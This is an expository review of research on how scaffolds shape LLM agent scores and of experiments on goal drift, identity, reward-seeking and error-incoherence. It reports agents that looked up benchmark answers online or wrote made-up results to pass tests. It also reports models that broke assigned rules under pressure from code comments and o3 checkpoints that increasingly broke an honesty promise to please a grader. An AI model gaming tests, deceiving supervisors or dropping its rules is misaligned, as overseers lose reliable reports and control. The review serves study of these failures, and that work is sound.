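Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. Scaffolds designed for a particular kind of task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks and 11 of 12 on software repairs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists drops in the leaderboard's scores when the general scaffold replaced a specialised one, from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 46% to 12% for GPT-5.

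That December, the leaderboard's developers reported a surprising result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They had been testing models in a newer version of CORE-Agent. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude models in Claude Code instead, scores on the hardest tasks changed as follows.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
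| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

After the developers corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose to 95%. Opus 4.1's loss was four tasks out of 45 in single runs, so it may be due to chance. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is much less likely to be. The developers suggested that Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

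A result from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, favours the second guess, though on different tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a very simple scaffold, using Opus 4.5 in both. To see how much the results depended on the particular tasks, it resampled them many times. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own Triframe scaffold, with Codex ahead in 14.5% of samples. If special training for Claude Code had caused the jump on CORE-Bench, Claude Code should probably have beaten ReAct too.

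Other figures suggest that more capable models depend less on elaborate scaffolds, at least for software repairs. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code scored 76.8% and a far more elaborate one scored 77.6%.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found something different on questions that require searching the web and reading files. Starace tried five models in three scaffolds: the simple ReAct loop, one that writes a plan before acting, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds when Starace excluded runs that hit a software bug, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures.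 Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the most capable Claude model gained the most from the structured ones.

This is good evidence for Herd's extra modules, but the simple loop had different tools from the others. Starace also switched off the models' written reasoning, partly to limit costs, so the planning scaffolds may have made up for reasoning the models would normally have done themselves.

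### Changing both at once

The newest study to vary both factors is Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*. They ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. Apart from one pairing that would not work, they tried every combination, for a total of 53,100 runs in November 2026. Average scores for the models ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. For the scaffolds, they ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. (Koc works on OpenClaw, the scaffold that came first, but it won by a hundredth of a point.)

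The comparison may understate the scaffold's effect, because the 12 models included some weak ones, while all five scaffolds were working products. A poor scaffold would have widened the range across scaffolds. The averages also hide larger differences between scaffolds for individual models. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, scored 56.0% in one scaffold and 38.1% in another. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.7% in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code, a gap of 11.5 points. The averages of the three leading models were 1.1 points apart, so the scaffold could matter more than the model for someone choosing among those three.

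An agent can also give different results when it repeats a task with the same model and scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared this variation with the effects of changing the model or scaffold, using seven models and three coding scaffolds. On 45 hard software repairs, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, or about six. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancel out in the total score, which stays the same if, for example, three tasks go from pass to fail and three go from fail to pass.

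Liu and Han also measured how much the files edited in two runs overlapped, where 1 means exactly the same files. The overlap was 0.80 for runs with the same model and scaffold, 0.79 for runs with different scaffolds, and 0.74 for runs with different models. The bug itself probably determines most of the choice of files, but the model had a detectable effect and the scaffold did not.

The remaining large scaffold effects went in opposite directions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model. At least part of the deficit may come from how OpenCode handled replies that hit their length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed.

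The gains from scaffolds are inconsistent, as the sceptics correctly said. But a cut-off reply is a technical fault, and it is weak evidence about whether the system has a goal.

### How planning moved into the model

Developers now train models on whole sequences of actions. They give the model a task, some tools and an automatic check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights so that successful sequences become more likely. This requires many tasks. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method in which a model explores the tools, then writes a task and a program that checks the answer. Developers can then train an agent on these tasks.

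Suppose the task is to get a program running. In one attempt, the model gets an error about a missing library and repeats the same command until it runs out of steps. In another, it reads the error, installs the library and passes the check. Training reinforces the second attempt. After enough examples like this, the model tends to respond to an error by trying something different, even without the sort of advice that CORE-Agent's developers had to put in the prompt.

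*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 pairings of model and scaffold and found that models now start almost all repairs of their own mistakes. It often matters whether the scaffold returns an error in a form that the model can use. Liu and Han also describe a finding from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) that capable models do as well with only a command line as with a richer set of tools.

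A small test by Liu and Han hints at the same shift. When they turned off a Qwen model's written reasoning, its score fell 11 points in the simplest scaffold but rose slightly in two richer ones. A scaffold may make up for missing reasoning, though the 11-point drop is only five tasks out of 45.

Memory still depends on the scaffold. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent a context window of only about 20,000 tokens. The number of tasks it solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the scaffold shortened old tool results and intervened if the agent stalled or repeated itself. Lewis made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Herd suggested something like the intervention in 2023.

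Training can also make a model's ability depend on a particular scaffold, even though the ability is in the weights. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

The model now plans, chooses tools, detects failures and usually decides when to stop, while the wrapper mostly carries out requests and keeps records. The view that was natural in 2023, of a passive text predictor inside an active wrapper, no longer works well. However, the model still does nothing until the wrapper calls it. Training may have given the model goals as well as skills, but these tests measure only the skills.

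### Why a higher score does not show unity

A scaffold can change whether an agent follows its rules without changing the rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested this with rules of conduct for banks. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. Another model showed no clear difference between scaffolds. The first result is what Perrier and Bennett would expect if an agent stores a rule but does not always use it.

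Across a broader set of safety tests, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the type of scaffold explained about 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the model about 1.5%. The choice of test explained far more than either. Scaffolds could still have large effects on particular tests, so these small averages are weak evidence that an agent keeps the same character in every scaffold.

Task scores are even weaker evidence, because an agent can score well without pursuing the goal it was given. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online, and others that wrote made-up results into their code to pass its tests. An agent can also score badly while being very persistent. In one METR run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the last step, then submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach.

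Grading can also obscure how agents differ. In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because they failed to name the files they had relied on. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that omission alone caused eight of nine attempts to fail in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. The pass rates suggest a large gap in competence, but most of the failed attempts had chosen the right restaurant.

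## Experiments on whether agents keep their goals

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try hard enough. Task scores don't distinguish between these causes, so researchers who want to study an agent's goals need tests that separate them.

### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They express it as a fraction:

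goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − result of random actions)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues estimated "full use of abilities" from smaller tasks because nobody can observe it directly. In one test, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the height, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. In another test, the model only had to report the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its error. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random pairs averaged 15 cm,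 the simulated builder 17 cm and the real model 16 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, in a plain loop without memory or planning aids. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Most models fell clearly short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a worse tower without taking them.

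The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a half-built tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. So goal-directedness may be a fairly stable trait of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not bring it near a full score.

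Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their replies short. A model that measures only once before moving on could be pursuing brevity effectively. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks goals. The method also assumes that a small task takes less motivation than a large one, which seems reasonable but is hard to check.

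### Looking for the goal inside the model

An agent can also fail while still pursuing its goal, because it has misread its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of failure by studying both an agent's moves and the activity inside its model.

The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, and had to reach a goal square in a maze written out as text. The researchers generated 300 mazes, ran the agent ten times in each, and compared its moves with the shortest routes. On the smallest grids, 7 squares across, 97% of its moves were among the best available, compared with 79% on grids 15 squares across. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference.

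Objects that looked like goals did affect the agent's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

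Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict what was in each square. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It was poor at finding walls but usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe reconstructed. They take this as evidence that many of the agent's failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a weak goal.

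That is plausible, but there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good, so a fair number of wrong moves would match by chance. The probe also shows only that the information is present. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they could not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The agent could also see the whole maze throughout, so it never had to remember its goal.

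### Drift under pressure

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal during a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, standing instructions at the start of the model's input, gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading. The agent also received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news that rivals were making more money. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal.

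The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent puts into suitable stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. When the goal was profit and the pressure was environmental, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goals were reversed, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply with a firmer prompt, which described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore emissions completely. The equivalent prompt for emissions also reduced drift sharply. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm, qualities that developers train into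 models.

In a harder version, the agent was instructed to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions later. It had to notice when the fund reached a certain size and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for new purchases was zero in all 240 runs, including runs with more than 90,000 tokens of history. Agents were generally worse at selling the unsuitable stocks they already held than at buying suitable ones.

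To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing period with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. This is consistent with the agents copying the pattern of their own history, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

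The agents' accounts of their goals largely matched their behaviour. At the end of the hardest runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that differed from the assigned one, but GPT-4o mini usually did. GPT-4o mini's departures from its assigned goal were therefore not just failures to act on a goal it could still state.

### Drift that agents inherit

If a language model continues whatever story its input contains, a bad history should change its goals even when its instructions stay the same. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with models from 2025 in the same trading simulation.

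They first repeated the original test with a firm prompt that told the agent to maximise profit. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, kept to its goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. They then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for ten more quarters. The instructions were the same, but the history now contained GPT-4o-mini's lapses over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both kept to the goal on their own, generally drifted further. Models that write out their reasoning before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

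| Test in the trading simulation | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 quarters under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o-mini |
| Taking over a drifted run | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) |
| Following a new goal after the system prompt changes | GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |
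| Obeying the system prompt when a user message contradicts it | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

Several models identified the right goal after taking over but still failed to carry it out. In some runs, they put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt included an instruction to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When they removed that instruction, GPT-5-mini drifted too. Some apparent goal loss may therefore come from uncertainty about what the instructions cover.

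The third test in the table shows that persisting with a goal is not always desirable. The agents pursued profit for 15 quarters. Then, without telling them, the researchers edited the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. An observer who assumed they had a lasting desire for profit would have predicted their behaviour very well, even though that goal now came only from their own history.

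Qwen3-235B also did fairly well at obeying the system prompt over a contradictory user, despite drifting elsewhere, so a developer could not safely infer resistance to drift from obedience to the system prompt, or the reverse. In a second simulation, the agent had to sort emergency patients by whether they had insurance and was pressured to sort them by medical need instead. Models that took over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure recovered much better than in the trading simulation, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. This may be because the sorting task was simpler, but other differences between the simulations could also explain it. Without a takeover, the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning drifted under pressure, although both had resisted it in the trading simulation.

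### Rules that conflict with training

Both simulations offered an artificial choice between two goals. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) moved the test into OpenCode, a coding scaffold. They put a rule in a file that OpenCode adds to the system prompt, then gave the agent 12 programming requests in random order. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others favoured speed, convenience or more useful data. They applied pressure through comments in the code that argued against the rule.

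At first, GPT-5 mini followed a rule to skip a security check for speed. By the ninth request, with comments urging it to restore the check, it broke the rule in all ten runs. It also never broke a rule to export personal data without anonymising it until comments objected, after which it broke the rule almost every time. It seldom gave way when the rule protected security or privacy and the comments argued against it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry in two of the three pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1 instead gave way most clearly when comments urged it to stop protecting privacy, and it told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

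GPT-5 mini and Haiku mainly broke the rules that conflicted with values they had probably acquired in training. If they had been forgetting rules at random, they would have broken both kinds about equally often, so their lapses look more like the effect of a second set of preferences. This resembles the coin-flip experiment at Anthropic, in which a model's trained preferences affected a prediction that had nothing to do with them.

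The agents also may not always have been wrong to break the rule. The strongest comment in one test was a compliance notice that banned raw exports of user data with immediate effect, on the grounds that outside auditors had flagged raw personal data in the output as critical and the company's lawyers had warned of major fines. A human programmer who read this would probably stop and ask someone. Saebo and colleagues worry, reasonably, that an attacker could write such a comment. They also admit that the rules were contrived to force a choice between two options, and they tested only values related to safety.

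### Acting on stated preferences

An agent's goals should also connect what it says in one setting with what it does in another. Survey researchers rely on this connection in people. For example, someone who tells an interviewer that taxes are too high should not usually argue for higher taxes over dinner. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents meet this standard, using nine open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters.

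They gave each agent a character with an age, sex, home region and education, then surveyed it alone about a topic such as taxes, remote work or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. The survey produced two scores from 1 to 5, one for the agent's preference and one for its openness to persuasion. They then paired agents for a conversation, and another language model rated how much the two agents agreed, also from 1 to 5. The main results below come from agents running on Gemma-3-12b.

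At first sight, the agents behaved much like people. Agreement averaged 3.76 when two agents had the same preference and 1.90 when their preferences were as far apart as possible. Pairs of more open agents also agreed more.

The resemblance did not hold in closer tests. Two agents that both strongly liked something had an average agreement of 4.8, but two that both strongly disliked it averaged 2.6, although in principle they had just as much to agree about. Telling both agents in an opposed pair to take a firm stance should have lowered their agreement, but agreement rose by 0.20. Among the most strongly opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed most. At least eight of the nine models failed each of these tests.

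Each conversation looked natural on its own, and the contradictions appeared only when Mooney and colleagues compared it with the surveys, so one good transcript is not enough to judge an agent's unity. But the models were small, and the agents were playing invented people, so the results concern how well a model sustains a role. The rating model might also have misrated gloomy conversations as disagreements, which would exaggerate the gap between shared likes and shared dislikes.

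### Putting a number on identity

Perrier and Bennett doubt that language-model agents are agents in the usual sense, and have tried to measure directly whether such a system keeps the same identity. *Agent Identity Evals* proposes five scores. Identifiability is the share of fresh starts in which the agent describes itself as expected. Continuity is the share of questions about earlier steps that it answers correctly, such as which ID number it received three turns ago. Consistency is how often it gives equivalent answers to reworded questions, and persistence is how similar its account of its identity and goals stays from session to session. Recovery is how far corrections restore it after a disruption.

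In small tests with GPT-4o-mini, the agent scored zero for identifiability in all five experiments because the name and role it gave did not match its assigned ones closely enough. The measure allows no partial credit, so a looser version might have given a different result. In an experiment on memory, the agent's persistence score was perfect both with and without a system that retrieved old material. Its plans were better without the system, which suggests that an agent can recall material reliably without using it well.

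In their later work, Perrier and Bennett gave continuity a different meaning, which requires no questions. They list the items that make up an agent's identity and record which of them are active at each step. The distance between two successive states is the number of items active in only one of them, divided by the total number of items. Continuity is 1 minus that distance:

continuity = 1 − (items that appeared or disappeared ÷ all items)

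Suppose an agent's identity consists of a goal, a role, a rule and a plan, all weighted equally, and compaction drops the rule. One item in four has changed, so continuity is 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The table shows two more steps.

| Step | Active items | Continuity with the step before | Share of original items present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | Goal, role, rule, plan | – | 100% |
| After compaction | Goal, role, plan | 0.75 | 75% |
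| Next step | Goal, role, plan | 1 | 75% |
| Scaffold rereads the rule from a file | Goal, role, rule, plan | 0.75 | 100% |

In the example, continuity returns to 1 once the agent stops changing, even though its rule is still missing, and falls again when the scaffold restores it. If the agent took 100 steps after first losing the rule and nothing else changed, its average continuity would be above 0.99 even though the rule was missing throughout. Continuity detects abrupt change, but detecting loss requires a separate comparison with the agent's original state, which Perrier and Bennett's revised identifiability score provides.

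Equal weights are also questionable, because a good agent should revise its plan often, while losing a safety rule once could be disastrous. Perrier and Bennett present their formula without experiments, so their work doesn't show how continuity scores relate to behaviour in real agents.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested newer agents in a setting closer to everyday use. They wrote 16 invented identities, each with a name, a predecessor (the "parent"), a mission, values and a way to address its human collaborator. The scaffold stored the identity in a file and loaded it at the start of each conversation. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each answered 32 sets of questions for each identity, producing 1,536 responses.

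When asked directly for the parent, the agents gave the right name in all 48 cases. When asked to describe themselves in four natural sentences, including where they came from, they named the parent in only one of 48. Much of this gap between knowing a fact and using it seems to come from the wording, since a person asked where they come from might well name a town and not their mother. In a follow-up with eight identities, the researchers asked explicitly for the name, the parent and the form of address, and the number of descriptions containing all three rose from none to seven.

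The questions about behaviour are more relevant to goals, because the agent had to make new decisions in line with its declared values and habits. With GPT-6 Astra as judge, average scores ranged from 56% to 83%, depending on the model and set of identities. The scores also depended a good deal on the judge. Claude Opus 5 gave overall scores 12.5 points lower for the same answers on half of the identities. Zhao and Zhao also collected only one response per condition, so their results are better evidence about how to test identity than about how much identity these agents have.

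### Does training give a model its own goal?

Almost all of these experiments put a goal or character into the agent's input and check whether the agent keeps it. Keeping an assigned goal is different from having one's own. A taxi driver keeps each passenger's destination in mind until the ride ends, but the driver's wish to earn a living carries over to the next ride. An agent with its own goal should show it across tasks, including those where the input doesn't mention it.

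One candidate comes from reinforcement learning. During training, a model may write code in one task and search the web in another, but an automatic grader scores the result in both. The model could learn to pursue the goal of each task, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

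Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model aiming for a high score behaves the same as one aiming to do good work whenever the grader rewards good work. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader favors one of two equally good coding styles and that users prefer the other, while the second copy learned the reverse.

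The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used a style in 80% of its answers and the second used it in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would mean the model tends to side with the grader. For most comparisons, they converted the rates to log-odds so that they could still detect changes in styles that were already very common or very rare. They used documents rather than a sentence in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the sentence as a test.

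The method sets the grader's preferences against those of users because a model that wants to please users might otherwise assume that they like whatever the grader likes. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please each of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

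| What the documents taught | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task; OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leaders prefer completing the task | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though not equally in every test. Preferences between users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the increase was fairly specific to the grader. Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

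This is the best evidence in these experiments that training can create something like a goal that no prompt assigns. Like other trained preferences, such a goal would survive compaction and the start of a new session. An agent with this goal could also look perfectly obedient, because it would pursue each task, but only as long as it believed that the grader wanted the task done.

The evidence has important gaps. The models were unfinished versions without safety training, and the documents may have favoured one side in ways the researchers missed. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both valuing reward itself and wanting it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to the model's own values, and they leave open which applies. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because a model might think about graders when it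 writes code but hardly at all in ordinary conversation. Their main tests all involved code, so they do not show that a model would have the same aim in other tasks, such as booking a holiday.

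## Repeated runs of the same task

If training gives a model a goal of its own, that goal should bias every run in the same direction. Researchers can look for this by running the same task many times and comparing the failures. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, several models attempted an expense claim three times, each time from the same starting point. Qwen scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third, Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, and Doubao scored 0.10 every time.

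Doubao may have made the same mistake each time, while Qwen could clearly do most of the task, but not reliably. Three attempts are too few to be confident about either model. If an agent is unified across runs, one run should predict the next, and the pattern of failures over more attempts would show how well it does.

### Bias and variance

Suppose an archer's arrows all land close together, 20 centimetres to the left of the bullseye. Another archer's arrows scatter widely, but their average position is exactly on the bullseye. Statisticians call a consistent miss bias, and they call scatter around the average variance. If error means the average squared distance from the target, the two add up to it:

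error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this decomposition to language models. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors in every run, while a score close to 1 means hardly any of its error is consistent across runs.

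A coding agent's target is to pass every unit test. Each unit test is a small program that checks one thing the code should do. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent always passes the first of two tests and always fails the second, its error is 0.5 because it fails half the tests. Its results never change, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

Now suppose the agent fails only test 1 in half its runs and only test 2 in the other half. It still fails one of the two tests in every run, so its error is still 0.5. But its average result on each test is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of a pass, so bias² is 0.5² = 0.25. Each result differs from that average by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. Its error-incoherence is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5.

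This calculation uses only the test results, so two runs that produced completely different code would have no variance between them if they passed and failed the same tests.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues had the commercial models give a probability for each option. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the average distance between that average answer and the answers in single runs. Other versions of these formulas gave similar patterns.

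### Thirty attempts at every question

Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They also trained very small models of their own for one test.

| Test | What the model had to do | What counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | Distance from the right answer |
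| SWE-bench | Repair real software, using tools | Failed unit tests |
| Model-written evaluations | Answer questions about matters such as its own shutdown | Distance from the answer labelled as safe |
| Synthetic optimiser | Move step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function | Distance from the lowest point |

The study sampled each question at least 30 times, because in a check with 100 samples the overall estimates settled at around 30. On GPQA and MMLU, it also varied the example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance on those benchmarks comes from differences in the input.

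The software test is the closest to the work an agent does. Each model attempted each of 500 repairs 30 times, for a total of 15,000 runs. The models worked in a simple ReAct loop with a command line, and a run ended after 250 messages or one hour.

On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample. This bears on whether a model has lasting goals, because a model with a firm preference for staying switched on, or firm indifference to it, should have answered more consistently. But Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical.

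### Longer runs, larger models

On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions for all three commercial models. It started lower for o3-mini than for o4-mini or the third model, but rose more steeply. In the other tests too, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer.

Tasks that take more actions are usually harder, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the 30 runs of each repair into those with more actions than the median and those with fewer. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had similar average scores. Splitting GPQA answers by reasoning length gave the same result.

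Longer reasoning may not cause the inconsistency. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues also made models reason for longer by raising a setting called the reasoning budget. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps a model go back and correct its mistakes. If long reasoning itself caused inconsistency, error-incoherence should have risen. A more natural reading is that models reason for longer once they have gone off track.

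Model size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the data were noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. If a larger model cuts bias² from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, its total error falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but variance's share of that error rises from a third to a half. Something similar happened in the synthetic test, where small models learned to copy a procedure for finding the lowest point of a function. The larger models got closer to that point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learned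 the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, reduces variance. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.25, averaging five answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.17. Averaging is harder to apply to an agent's actions than to quiz answers, because some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

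### The hot mess theory

The paper's title comes from a hypothesis that Sohl-Dickstein (2023), later one of its authors, proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The hypothesis is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent it tends to be, where an agent is coherent if a single fixed goal explains its behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the familiar worry that an advanced AI might pursue a slightly wrong goal relentlessly and with superhuman skill assumes that a very intelligent system will also be very coherent. People are intelligent, yet they often undermine their own plans.

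To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists. Some of them drew up a list of 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence and another six by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

This was a survey of opinion, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been judging different things. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein noted that a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less coherent because people understand fewer of its actions.

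Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that has an ability of 10 and applies 90% of it would have an effective ability of 9. An agent that has an ability of 100 and applies only 50% would be much less coherent but have an effective ability of 50. Critics of the theory have emphasized this because a system that wastes half its effort could still overpower people.

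The 2026 experiments were meant to replace opinions with measurements. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. Their hypothetical example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

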